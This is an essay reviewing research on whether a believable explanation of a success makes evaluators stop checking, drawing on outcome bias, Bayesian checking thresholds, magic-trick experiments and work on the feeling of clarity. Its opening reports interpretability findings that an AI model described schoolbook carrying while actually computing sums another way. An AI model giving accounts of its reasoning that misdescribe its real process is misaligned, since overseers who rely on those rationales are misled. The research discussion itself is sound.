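# Do plausible explanations of a success make evaluators stop checking?

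## What the question asks, and when checking less is reasonable

People who evaluate work usually see both a result and an account of how someone reached it. A teacher marks a student's answer and working. A hospital board knows whether the patient recovered and why the surgeon operated. A programmer who takes code from an AI system sees the tests pass and reads the system's summary of the changes. Psychologists, medical researchers and auditors have long studied how such judgments go wrong, and AI researchers have recently begun to as well. A suspicion common to much of this work is that people stop testing a believable account when the result is good. This is harder to confirm than it looks, because testing less after a success is often sensible.

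In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what happens inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. The model combines two parallel routes to get 95. One estimates the rough size of the total, near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a component that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They traced this longer exchange too and found the same components as before. Their technique recovers only part of what goes on in a model, but they also had causal evidence. The addition-table component also helps to predict years in journal citations, and when they swapped it there for the component that handles 9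 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The *outcome*, meaning the result under judgment, is 95. The *rationale*, the explanation an AI system gives for its answer, is the account of carrying. The *process* is whatever actually produced the answer, here a rough estimate and a remembered digit. *Sound reasoning* means steps that support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. The rationale meets that standard, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but it is a false description of the process. Anthropic's researchers attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to do sums in a different way. The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants the total, but someone who concludes from the explanation that the model will carry correctly through a forty-digit sum is relying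 on a procedure that the model did not run.

### Right answers, wrong answers and the reasoning behind them

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or flawed. A judge who looks only at the answer assesses the reasoning correctly when both are good or both are bad, but misjudges sound reasoning that leads to a wrong answer and flawed reasoning that leads to a right one.

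Good reasoning can lead to a bad outcome when chance is involved. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students the case of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If the physician operates and the man dies, the decision is still as good as it would have been had he lived. Good reasoning with a bad result is less common in problems with a fixed answer, because valid steps from true premises cannot reach a false conclusion. But a faulty answer key can cause a well-reasoned, correct answer to be marked wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from a well-known AI benchmark and judged the official answer wrong or physically defective in 16 of them.

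A *right answer with flawed reasoning* is a solution whose final answer is correct but whose steps do not support it. The grading instructions in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) include a problem that asks for m+n, where m/n is a probability. The true probability is 7/22, but the solver's faulty logic yields 9/20. Both fractions give 29, so the answer earns full marks. In another of the paper's examples, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line writes x = 73, which happens to be correct.

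Yeadon and colleagues sorted 237 AI solutions to hard physics problems. They found 130 with the right answer and no errors, 24 with the right answer and at least one false step, and 83 with the wrong answer, all of which contained a false step. Only two of the 24 had an error in the argument for the conclusion. The other errors were in side remarks, in explorations that the model abandoned or repaired, or in calculations whose slips didn't change the requested answer. So 16% of the solutions with right answers contained a false step, but only about 1% had a flaw that undermined the conclusion.

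### Accepting, checking and finding errors

Researchers measure three things that are easy to confuse. *Acceptance* is whether a person believes the explanation, rates it highly or acts on it. *Checking* is the effort a person spends testing it, as shown by time spent, repeated measurements and questions asked. The third is the errors the person finds. Experimenters often measure this with a *planted error*, a known flaw they insert into the material so that they can count who notices it.

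Accepting an explanation, checking it less and missing its flaws are different things, and none is a safe measure of another. A reader may accept an explanation after an hour of hard testing, or reject it at a glance. A reader may also work through every line and still miss a flaw for lack of knowledge. Research on automation met this problem early in studying complacency, which roughly means failing to keep a proper watch on a machine. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that some researchers infer complacency only when an operator has missed a failure. They call this somewhat circular, since the supposed effect is then part of the definition. Eye-tracking measures an operator's watching more directly. In studies they review, operators who missed automation failures had also looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated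 task.

Success can make an explanation more credible, and an explanation can make an answer more credible. Either can reduce checking, but evidence for one of these three effects is not evidence for the others. For example, if a student rates a surgeon more highly after a patient recovers, the rating shows that the student's opinion changed, but not whether the student would check less.

### A benchmark for checking

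Suppose that 70% of the rationales an evaluator sees are sound, and that sound rationales lead to right answers 95% of the time and flawed ones 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 rationales, 665 of the 700 sound ones and 90 of the 300 flawed ones lead to right answers. Sound reasoning is then behind 665 of the 755 right answers, or 88%. An evaluator who learns that an answer is right should therefore raise their confidence in the reasoning from 70% to 88%. This increase follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, so it isn't a bias.

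If flawed rationales instead gave right answers 80% of the time, with everything else unchanged, 240 of the 300 flawed rationales would succeed. There would then be 905 right answers, and only 665 of them, or 73%, would come from sound rationales. The evaluator would therefore learn almost nothing from a right answer about whether the rationale behind it was sound.

Whether to check is a separate question. A check that would catch any flaw is worthwhile when the probability of a flaw, multiplied by the loss from letting it through, exceeds the value of the resources the check uses. For example, if those resources are worth 15% of the loss, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw is above 15%.

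| What the evaluator knows | Chance of a flaw | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome not yet known | 30% | Yes |
| Right answer; flawed rationales succeed 30% of the time | 12% | No |
| Right answer; flawed rationales succeed 80% of the time | 27% | Yes |

On these figures, success is a good reason to stop checking if flawed rationales succeed less than about 39% of the time. Above that rate, the evaluator should keep checking as if the success had not happened. How often bad reasoning gets the right result therefore matters most, but evaluators seldom know this rate. It will be high for yes-or-no questions and for software tests that a bad patch can pass, and low where the answer could have been any of a million numbers. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, it was 22%, and a right answer raised the chance that the reasoning was error-free from 55% to 84%.

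Several of the rule's simplifications matter. Real checks miss some flaws. A check that catches only half of them is worth half as much, which doubles the threshold to 30%, so even before the outcome is known, the expected benefit of checking only equals the effort. Success can also reduce the loss from a flaw. If the evaluator wanted only the answer and now knows it is right, a flaw in the reasoning does no further harm. The flaw does do harm if someone will reuse the method, teach it, or take it as a sign of how the system will do next time. If a right answer halves the loss, the threshold again rises to 30%, and checking is no longer worthwhile even where flawed rationales succeed 80% of the time.

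Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on whose loss is counted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that skimming a code change becomes rational, even for careful reviewers, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. In the example, a reviewer who would bear a third of the loss has a threshold of 45% and would not check, with or without a success. The organisation, which bears the whole loss, would want the check done. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), checking can also create more work, because a worker who detects an error in the AI's output must then redo the task.

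Checking is rarely all or nothing. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models how much time AI saves, a worker chooses how many minutes to spend checking a draft. As before, checking is not worth the time below a certain error rate. Above it, the best checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate, so each halving of that rate cuts the same number of minutes until none are left. An overconfident worker who thinks errors are a third as common as they are, but still checks a little, lets through three times as many as they would with the right estimate. The worker follows the rule correctly but starts from the wrong error rate. An evaluator who thinks flawed rationales succeed 30% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, makes the same kind of mistake and stops checking after a success that should have changed nothing.

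### What a plausible explanation is worth

Plausibility should be weighed as evidence in the same way as success. A plausible rationale is evidence of soundness only if sound rationales seem plausible more often than flawed ones do, and the strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. If a system's sound and flawed rationales are equally convincing, a reader's conviction, however strong, is not evidence that a rationale is sound.

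The ratio depends on the reader as well as the text. Yeadon and colleagues had eight AI models read the physics solutions, without the official answers, and report whether each contained an error. Here, a report of "no error" stands in for "sounds plausible". The open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B passed 74% of the clean solutions and 66% of the flawed ones, while Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 96% of the clean ones and 27% of the flawed ones. If an evaluator starts out 70% confident in the reasoning, a pass from Qwen raises that confidence to 72%, and a pass from Fable raises it to 89%. With the costs above, checking is still worthwhile after Qwen's approval but not after Fable's. Human readers must differ in much the same way, and a novice who finds an expert's argument plausible may be closer to Qwen's position than they realize.

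On a stricter view, an explanation should not change an ideal reasoner's judgment at all. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that an explanation of an AI recommendation may contain nothing beyond the facts of the case and the recommendation. A perfectly rational person who has both could work out whatever the explanation offers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) accepts this for ideal agents and shows formally that such explanations can still help people with limited powers of reasoning. For example, a rationale with numbered steps can make checking easier by showing the reader where to look. But when checking takes less effort, the threshold for checking falls, so by the rule a clear rationale should often lead to more checking. A reader who skips the check because a rationale is clear needs separate grounds for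 thinking that clear rationales are more often sound.

### When judging by outcomes is justified

Hershey and Baron (1992) ask in the subtitle of *Judgment by outcomes* when such judgment is justified. According to Lipshitz's reply, *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), they complained that research had failed to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. They had already set out the grounds for such a complaint in their 1988 paper, which divides information about a decision by who has it. Actor Information is what only the decision-maker knew at the time, Judge Information is what only the evaluator knows, typically the outcome, and Joint Information is what both know.

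Outcomes are fair evidence when there is Actor Information, meaning that the decision maker knew something the evaluator does not. An evaluator who does not know what odds a surgeon faced may reasonably suppose that they were worse if the patient died. Baron and Hershey allow that, for an evaluator who knows only the outcome, a bad decision is a reasonable first guess at the cause of a disaster. They observe that nobody sets up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Evaluators can also use outcomes to learn about similar future cases, just as someone drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck learns something about the proportion of red cards. Nothing can be learned this way from an ordinary deck that is reshuffled after each draw, because the proportion is already known.

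Actor Information doesn't justify using the outcome when the evaluator already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, because the outcome then adds no evidence about the quality of the decision. An evaluator whose rating still changes shows *outcome bias*, which is rating the same decision or reasoning higher because it turned out well, beyond what the outcome shows about its quality. Baron and Hershey found this bias among students in experiments designed to give evaluators all the relevant information. They distinguished it from *hindsight bias*, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how predictable it was beforehand. Hindsight bias can contribute to outcome bias, for example by making a death on the operating table look foreseeable, but ratings can shift even when the evaluator has the true odds in writing.

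An AI system's rationale is an odd case for this scheme. Evaluators can read the whole text, so it looks like Joint Information, and an evaluator who could follow every step would not need the outcome to judge the argument. But few evaluators can follow every step of a hard derivation. For the rest, the outcome provides information about flaws they could not have seen. Evaluators who have only the text also cannot see the process that produced the answer, as the example of adding 36 and 59 showed.

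Lipshitz objected that Hershey and Baron's criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "if A then B" and "B" to "A". The charge would be fair against anyone who reasoned that good thinking usually succeeds, this succeeded, and so this was good thinking. That argument leaves out how often bad thinking succeeds. If bad thinking succeeds 80% of the time, success is very weak evidence of good thinking. An inference that takes this rate into account is ordinary Bayesian revision, which is not a fallacy. Lipshitz's other point seems right: one can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether they are wrong to. Such a study shows what influences people's judgments, and calling that influence an error takes a further step.

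Judging whether someone checks too little requires comparing how much they check with a benchmark. Merritt and colleagues report a proposal to define complacency with automation by comparing how often operators look with how often they ought to. They add that turning away from a highly reliable machine to do other work may be rational. Guo and colleagues similarly criticize how experimenters usually define *overreliance*, as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Suppose an adviser is right nine times in ten, and a person who is right six times in ten alone cannot tell the good advice from the bad. The person's best policy is to accept everything, but the usual definition would count every wrong answer they accept, one in ten, as overreliance. Guo and colleagues instead compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and measure the shortfall in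 lost payoff. They also separate the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss due to following it on the wrong occasions.

By this standard, an evaluator errs by checking less than the odds and the stakes warrant. Accepting a flawed rationale after a success, or checking less than before, is not necessarily a mistake. To show that evaluators make this error, an experimenter needs to know how often flawed reasoning succeeds in the task, how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed flaw would do. Otherwise, the experimenter must design the task so that the outcome carries no information about the reasoning.

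## Magic tricks with a false explanation

An experimenter can use a magic trick to show people a success and offer them an explanation that the experimenter knows is wrong. A *false solution* is a wrong explanation of a trick that the magician suggests to keep the audience from discovering the real method. *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* (Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the Egg Bag. The magician makes an egg disappear into a secret compartment of a cloth bag while pretending to sneak it under one arm. When the magician shows the seemingly empty bag, people give it little attention because they think they know where the egg is.

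The example fits the suspicion that a believable account stops people from checking, but it rests on magicians' experience of audiences, and magicians can be right that a technique works but wrong about why. *Expertise in magicians* (Kuhn, Pailhès and Cole, 2025) found that magicians judge their performances mainly by watching the audience react and rarely use questionnaires. The paper also describes an earlier study of a technique for making a spectator take a particular card. Magicians thought the technique's success depended most on the delay between the deceptive move and the spectator's choice, but the delay made no difference in the experiment.

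Some psychologists have tested whether a false solution to a magic trick keeps people from finding the real method, and others have tested whether people come to believe the performer's story.

### Finding the real method

Thomas and Didierjean (2016), in *Magicians fix your mind*, had people choose one of six face-down cards. The magician then revealed that he had predicted the choice. The secret was that all six cards were the same. Participants who were told before the trick that he could influence their choice with his gestures were less likely to work this out than people who had only watched. The suggestion still hindered them when the researchers asked whether they could find another solution if theirs was wrong. Once the researchers explicitly ruled out the gestures, most participants found the secret.

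Thomas and Didierjean attribute the result to mental economy, since using an available answer takes less effort than searching for an alternative that may not exist. That can be sensible, especially for a participant who loses nothing by naming the wrong secret. However, the available answer was oddly poor, because steering a free choice by waving one's hands is far-fetched compared with using six identical cards.

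Psychologists call this kind of fixation on a first solution the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes how Abraham Luchins asked volunteers in 1942 to measure out water with imaginary jugs. One problem gave them jugs holding 21, 127 and 3 units and asked for 100. The answer is to fill the largest jug, pour off 21 and then pour off 3 twice. After a few similar problems, people kept using this routine even when a shorter one would do. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the routine works, but so does filling the 23 and pouring off 3. People were also more likely to fail problems that the routine could not solve. With jugs of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the routine gives 42, while filling the 28 and pouring off 3 gives the answer. Luchins allowed two and a half minutes, which some people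 spent retrying the old routine.

Bilalić, McLeod and Fernand Gobet later found the same effect in chess masters. The masters had to find the quickest checkmate in positions that contained a familiar five-move solution and a shorter, less familiar one. Most found the familiar solution and missed the shorter one, although they could find the shorter one when it was the only solution on the board. Eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the pieces and squares of the familiar solution even while they said they were searching for a better one. So people can try to check, and honestly report that they are checking, while still focusing on the solution they already have.

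*It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones?* (Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn, 2018) tested whether a false solution still hinders people from finding the real one after they have seen it refuted. Each of 120 students in London saw one version of a card trick, performed live for them alone. The magician put the queen of clubs face down on top of the deck and announced that it would travel to his back pocket. He then took out a duplicate queen of clubs that had been in the pocket from the start.

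The three versions differed in what he did with his left hand on the way. In one, he made an exaggerated, clumsy show of hiding the top card in his palm, then went straight to the pocket. In another, he held up the hand with the fingers spread to show the spectator it was empty. In the last, he began the clumsy palming, froze, and opened his hand to show it was empty. Afterwards he asked each student what the secret was, with no time limit.

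| Students' answer | Pretended to palm the card | Showed an empty hand | Pretended to palm, then showed an empty hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate card (correct) | 12.5% | 87.5% | 60% |
| Palmed card | 82.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Sleight of hand or misdirection, no details | 0% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Don't know | 5% | 10% | 25% |

The drop from 87.5% to 12.5% is the most striking contrast in these figures, but the conditions differed in two ways. Students who were shown an empty hand did not get the hint, and they also saw proof that the magician had not palmed the card. Students who saw only the pretended palming had no such proof, and palming fitted everything they had seen. They accepted a good explanation that was false, but their answers don't show that they reasoned badly.

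Two groups saw that the hand was empty, so comparing them isolates the effect of the false solution. In one, 35 of 40 students (87.5%) found the duplicate, and in the other, 24 of 40 (60%) did. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, but with groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 46 percentage points.

Only one student who saw the refutation still said that the magician had palmed the card. Most of the others who missed the secret said that they didn't know it. The false solution had kept some of them from finding the right answer even though they had given it up. A researcher who counted only the people who still accepted it would have missed almost all of this effect.

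To explain this, Thomas and colleagues propose that the pretended palming gives spectators more than one idea. The obvious idea is that the queen is in the magician's hand. The less obvious one is an assumption that there is only one queen, which must somehow get from the deck to the pocket. When spectators see that the hand is empty, they drop the obvious idea but keep the assumption, so they look for some other way of moving the card and find none. This account, which the researchers call the peripheral representation hypothesis, accounts well for the number of students who had no answer. But the magician announced in every version that the queen would travel, and 87.5% of the students who saw no palming still got past the assumption. The palming must therefore have strengthened it, but the researchers did not ask students whether they had ever considered a second queen.

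*Working wonders?* (2014), an earlier study by Danek, Fraps and colleagues that used magic tricks as puzzles, offers some support. In one experiment, viewers solved more tricks when they were given verbal cues that were relevant to the secret but didn't reveal it. If a cue can weaken an unhelpful assumption, a misleading gesture can presumably do the opposite.

It is less clear why the false solution outlasted its disproof in 2018 but not in 2016. Thomas and colleagues point out that the students in London had come up with the palming explanation themselves after seeing a suspicious-looking hand, whereas the earlier participants had heard an unlikely claim and perhaps accepted it only as better than nothing. In *Magic trick study*, Goldsmiths' account of the research, Kuhn similarly attributes the fixation to the effort of constructing a solution. This may be right, but the two experiments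 also used different tricks and different kinds of disproof. In one, the experimenter disproved the false solution verbally, while in the other, participants saw an empty hand. Any of these differences could be responsible, and an experiment would need to vary them separately to settle the matter.

The London result has other weaknesses. It depends on one trick, and the performer was the paper's first author, who knew what he expected to find and acted the crucial gesture live. The researchers also recorded the students' answers but not their effort. The students who failed may have given up early, which would mean they checked less, or they may have thought as long as everyone else but, like the chess masters, kept returning to the wrong part of the problem.

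Confidence is not much help here in telling a real solution from a false one. Students who found the duplicate after seeing the palming refuted were about as sure of it as those who had never seen the palming, at 4.9 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Danek and colleagues showed 34 tricks to 50 people and found that solutions that came with a sudden "aha" were more often correct than those reached step by step, and that people were more confident in them. Some sudden solutions are still wrong, though. In other work with magic tricks, confidence tracked accuracy less closely for sudden solutions than for gradual ones, and people were more likely to stick to a wrong solution they met again in a later test if it had first come suddenly. An "aha" is therefore some evidence of being right, but it may also lead people to stop looking.

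### Believing the performer's story

A spectator trying to work out a trick at least knows there is a hidden method to find. Mentalism, the branch of magic that imitates mind-reading and prediction, often comes with a story that the audience may believe. According to *Explaining apparently impossible phenomena* (Gronchi, Perini and colleagues, 2024), mentalists presented themselves as psychics until around 1980. When that stopped being credible, they began to claim expertise in body language, suggestion and similar skills, though the tricks still work by ordinary conjuring.

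The newer story can convince specialists. Nautilus, in *This Man Wants Magic to Be a Branch of Psychology*, describes how it fooled Kuhn's doctoral supervisor, an expert on priming, the influence of cues that people don't consciously register. On television, the British mentalist Derren Brown asked two advertising professionals to invent a brand for a taxidermy business. They came up with "Animal Heaven", and Brown then produced a nearly identical name, tagline and logo, which he had apparently planted in their minds. This is only an anecdote, but a telling one, because the supervisor knew far more than most viewers about what priming can do.

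In *Fake science*, Lan, Mohr and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of a false explanation on 90 psychology students in a lecture theatre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their lecturer hid a coin in one hand, and a performer correctly said which hand it was in four times out of four. The performer claimed to be using suggestion, tiny facial expressions and muscle movements, but he had a conjuring device that located the coin.

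The students answered the same 15 questions before and after, three on each of five supposed skills, such as reading muscle movements. The questions asked whether the student believed in the principle, whether the performer could use it or had used it in the demonstration, and whether it would work in other situations. Belief that he could use or had used the skills rose by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. Belief that they work elsewhere rose by 0.38, and belief in the principles themselves barely changed. The paper's conclusion that such shows perpetuate false beliefs about psychology therefore needs some care. The students became more convinced that a performer could, say, read faces to find a coin, and somewhat more convinced that people could do the same sort of thing outside the lecture theatre, but hardly more convinced that faces betray thoughts.

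Part of that change was reasonable. Suppose a gifted reader of faces could pick the right hand 70% of the time. That person would get four out of four in 24% of attempts, a guesser in 6%, and someone with a reliable device nearly always. A perfect score should therefore make face-reading look about four times as likely as before relative to guessing, but about four times less likely relative to a device. The performer's perfect record must have made the demonstration impressive, but it was better evidence for a device than for face-reading. The students still rated psychological skill above trickery as the explanation. This does not prove they made an error, because a student who initially thought a hidden device very unlikely could still have preferred psychology.

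Lan and colleagues could not measure how much the success contributed to the change in belief, because they had no group that answered the questions twice without a demonstration and none that heard the performer's claims and then watched him fail. Hearing a confident speaker describe these skills in a psychology lecture might have raised belief on its own.

Half the students had read that the performer belonged to a magic association and half that he belonged to a psychology association. This made no difference to how they explained the demonstration or what they believed afterwards, so the warning that he practised magic seems to have given no protection. Lan and colleagues concede that the wording may have been too subtle and that the university setting may have lent the performance authority. The lecturer had also told everyone that the experiment was about "mental magic", so the psychology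 group had a warning too.

Other experiments with labels give mixed results. In *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation* (2015), Mohr, Koutrakis and Kuhn found that people leaned towards a psychic explanation when the performer was labelled a psychic and towards conjuring when he was labelled a magician. In *Magic Performances* (2018), Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues staged a more convincing psychic event and found no such difference. *Conjuring cognition*, a review of magic in teaching, describes a classroom experiment in which some students knew for certain they were about to watch a magician. About a third of them decided afterwards that he was psychic.

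Revealing how a trick is done seems to change people's beliefs more than labelling the performer does. Lan and colleagues mention work by several of the same researchers in which the performer's label made a difference only after people had learned the method. They also describe an experiment in which Eugene Subbotsky showed children a spell that seemed to burn and scratch a postage stamp. Most of the older children, aged up to nine, had denied that magic was real, but the majority came to believe in it after seeing the stamp. They became doubtful again when Subbotsky explained the trick, while the younger children still believed in magic after hearing the explanation. Despite their general scepticism, then, the older children accepted magic until they had a specific alternative, which suggests that people sometimes keep a bad explanation because they lack a better one.

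In an earlier study by Gronchi and Zemla, most students attributed a mentalism trick to advanced psychological skill, but they had to think up their own explanation, and the real method is hard to guess. In a new experiment, Gronchi and colleagues supplied the explanations. They showed 654 students in Florence one of two videos and asked them to choose between a physical mechanism, such as magnets, adhesives or sleight of hand, and psychological manipulation of the spectator's choices. The instructions ruled out camera tricks and accomplices.

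In the mentalism video, a chess grandmaster freely picks a white bishop from a board, and the performer talks about what may have influenced the choice. He then invites the grandmaster to take a different piece, but all the others are stuck to the board. In the other video, a magician makes a spectator's card turn up reversed in the middle of a shuffled deck. Among psychology students, 91% chose psychological manipulation as the explanation for the chess trick and 57% for the card trick. Among engineering and architecture students, the figures were 57% and 42%.

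Most students chose the performer's story even when they were offered a feasible alternative. But the story may not explain all of these choices. Well over half the psychology students chose psychological manipulation even for a card trick, which suggests that they brought the explanation with them. The students' field made about as much difference as the type of trick. The videos also differed in far more than the presence of a psychological story, and the chess trick may have made the physical option look incomplete. Glue explains why the other pieces would not move, but it does not explain why the grandmaster reached for the bishop unless the student realised that the pieces might have come unstuck and stuck again on demand.

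The second experiment dealt with much of this by having a professional magician perform the same card effects with different stories. In one effect, the spectator thinks of a number from 1 to 12, pockets that many cards from the top of the deck and lays out the next twelve like the hours on a clock. The magician has memorised the order of the top cards, so he can work out from the layout how many are missing. Some of the 278 psychology students heard that the cards were communicating with the magician. Others heard a mentalist's introduction about reading and influencing minds, and the spectator chose an "hour" instead of a number. The remaining students saw a trick that relied on sleight of hand, again with one story or the other.

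Students who heard the mentalist's version gave fewer feasible explanations. Neither the type of trick nor a writing exercise meant to prompt analytical or intuitive thinking had a statistically reliable effect. Gronchi and colleagues discuss a pattern in which analytical thinking seemed to help with one of the mentalism videos, but with so few students in each condition, it may well be noise. The story's effect was only moderately secure (p = 0.033), but it is still the best evidence here that an explanation attached to a success can change what people believe about its cause, because the tricks being explained were the same.

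In the third experiment, 236 psychology students read about an impossible event set in either a theatre or a research laboratory. In one event, a metal cube floated above a table. In the other, a woman secretly wrote down a number from 1 to 100 and answered five questions, truthfully or not, while a man watched her and then identified the number as 47. The students explained what had happened, and the researchers judged whether each explanation was feasible and whether the student thought the event was a trick.

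| Event and setting | Gave a feasible explanation | Thought the effect was real |
|---|---|---|
| Floating cube, theatre | 55 of 59 | 1 of 59 |
| Floating cube, laboratory | 44 of 53 | 29 of 53 |
| Number-reading, theatre | 9 of 67 | 47 of 67 |
| Number-reading, laboratory | 7 of 57 | 46 of 57 |

Almost all students thought the cube was a trick when it was shown on stage, but about half thought it was a real phenomenon when it was shown in a laboratory. With the number, most thought the man had really read the woman's behaviour, whatever the setting. Yet they could have found reason to doubt this within a minute by checking the written scenario. Two of the five questions were about trains and chocolate, and a third was about whether the number meant something to her, such as a date. Only the last two narrowed it down much, by asking whether it was above 50 and whether it was even. From those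 answers, even a perfect lie detector would have shown only that the number was odd and no higher than 50, which leaves 25 possibilities.

Few students seem to have made that calculation, which is understandable. The text presented the event they were explaining as fact, and nothing depended on their answer. As psychology students in a psychology study, they may also have thought the researchers wanted a psychological explanation.

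Gronchi and colleagues suggest that people accept the mentalist's story because they rely on what others in their society appear to know. Few of us understand much about body language or magnets, but we have all heard that experts exist. Pinetti, an eighteenth-century conjuror, used this habit when he called himself a professor of mathematics and natural philosophy. In another experiment by Subbotsky, which Lan and colleagues also describe, adults watched an object transform and were more willing to attribute the change to an electronic device than to a spell, although nobody had told them how a device could do this. On this account, an explanation's plausibility depends a good deal on which experts the audience already trusts. Plausibility is then weak evidence about the trick, because a performer can pick the story to suit the audience.

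### When the performer gets the card slightly wrong

In all the experiments so far, the trick succeeds, so they cannot show whether success made the explanation more credible. *Too perfect to be good?* (Pailhès, Lee and Kuhn, 2022) comes closest to testing this. It concerns a theory among magicians that a flawless trick can reveal its method, because it leaves the audience with only the true explanation. In the paper's video, a magician appears to read the mind of a woman, actually an accomplice, to identify her card, the nine of diamonds. He names the colour and suit correctly, then gets the number right in one version and says six in another. In a further version, he says six but explains that he must have seen the nine upside down in his mind.

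The researchers asked 338 people to rate the performance and explain it. The perfect version impressed them most, the mistake with an excuse came second, and the mistake without an excuse impressed them least. The perfect version also led more people to suspect, correctly, an accomplice or some other staging, while the mistake without an excuse led more people to say that the performer had been guessing. Overall, about 35% gave a psychological or pseudoscientific explanation and only 9% identified the staging. Pailhès and colleagues say in their discussion that the mistake also made psychological explanations more common, but the follow-up tests they report show differences only for guessing and staging.

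If success simply made the performer's story more believable, complete success should have favoured mind-reading as an explanation, but there was no sign of that. Viewers' explanations shifted roughly in line with the odds. A guesser names the right suit one time in four and the exact card one time in 52, so luck is a plausible explanation for a near miss but not for a direct hit. An accomplice makes a direct hit almost certain. The two performances differed only mildly, since even the flawed one got two things out of three right, and some viewers may have seen it as a partial success and others as a failure. The comparison also covers only one trick, and the researchers measured what people thought of it, not how hard they tried to work it out.

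People who gave psychological explanations were more impressed than the rest and enjoyed the trick more. Pailhès and colleagues caution that people may enjoy a trick because it seems to involve mind-reading, or may explain it as mind-reading because they enjoyed it. If the first is true, a spectator who looks for the accomplice risks losing some of the pleasure and gains nothing practical by being right.

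## Whether a satisfying explanation ends inquiry

*Explanatory satisfaction* is the feeling that an explanation has answered the question, and people can have it without understanding the answer. In *The seductions of clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that we treat a feeling of this kind as a sign that we have thought enough. If he is right, evaluators could stop checking a success simply because a plausible explanation of it feels clear.

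### Clarity as a signal to stop

Someone deciding how to vote or where to spend money meets more evidence than they could assess. They must leave most of their inquiries unfinished, so they need a quick way to tell when they have done enough. Nguyen supposes that one of the signals people use is the sense of clarity, the feeling that goes with understanding something. They keep investigating while they feel confused and move on once the matter seems clear. On this account, they can still reopen a question that seems clear, but it becomes a lower priority.

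People can feel that something is clear without understanding it. Nguyen thinks this is unavoidable if the feeling of clarity is to save any effort as a signal to stop investigating. Being sure of full understanding would take an exhaustive investigation, and the signal is useful only because it comes sooner. But then anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can get other people to stop too soon. A manipulator's account only has to feel clear before anyone reaches its flaws, and it can be neater than an honest account because it doesn't have to be true.

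Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which supply a quick explanation for almost any event, and the scores that institutions use to summarize complicated things. Scores can do harm even if nobody intends it. A university may have good administrative reasons for computing grade averages, but its students may then judge their education by the average without asking whether it measures what they care about.

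Nguyen cites research showing that people more readily believe statements that are familiar or printed in a legible font, though that research concerns acceptance, not checking. Nguyen grants that readers may doubt whether anyone would abandon an important inquiry just because an idea was easy to process. Nguyen therefore relies on a fuller imitation of understanding, in which loose facts seem to fit together and new explanations come easily. Nguyen argues that the supposition would explain observations from psychology, sociology and history, but says that this makes it only "a plausible hypothesis" until someone tests it.

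The philosopher J. D. Trout had criticised reliance on the same feeling in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002). Scientists and laypeople take the sense of understanding as a cue that an explanation is correct. Trout argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and attributed it partly to overconfidence and hindsight bias. If he is right, knowing how something turned out may itself make people feel that they understand why.

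On Nguyen's reading, Trout advises scientists largely to ignore the feeling of clarity and to judge explanations by prediction and testing. Nguyen replies that Trout is imagining inquirers with essentially unlimited resources. The advice may suit science, where generations of researchers share the work, but people making everyday decisions need a stopping rule they can apply quickly. That need explains why people rely on the feeling, but it doesn't make the feeling more accurate. Nguyen also mentions the policy of setting a standard in advance and stopping at the first solution that meets it. For example, an auditor who decides beforehand to recompute ten entries doesn't need a feeling of clarity to know when to stop, and many professional evaluators could do something similar.

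Nguyen thinks false clarity survives best where mistakes have no obvious consequences, as in morality. Collapsed bridges soon expose a bad theory of bridge-building, but this protection is only partial. A bridge can stay up even if its builder is wrong about why, just as a mentalist can name the correct card without being able to read faces.

### Feeling that one understands

There is good experimental evidence that people can feel they understand something when they don't. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil in which people rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, and rated their understanding lower afterwards. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Rozenblit and Keil found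 that it was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible reason, which is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work.

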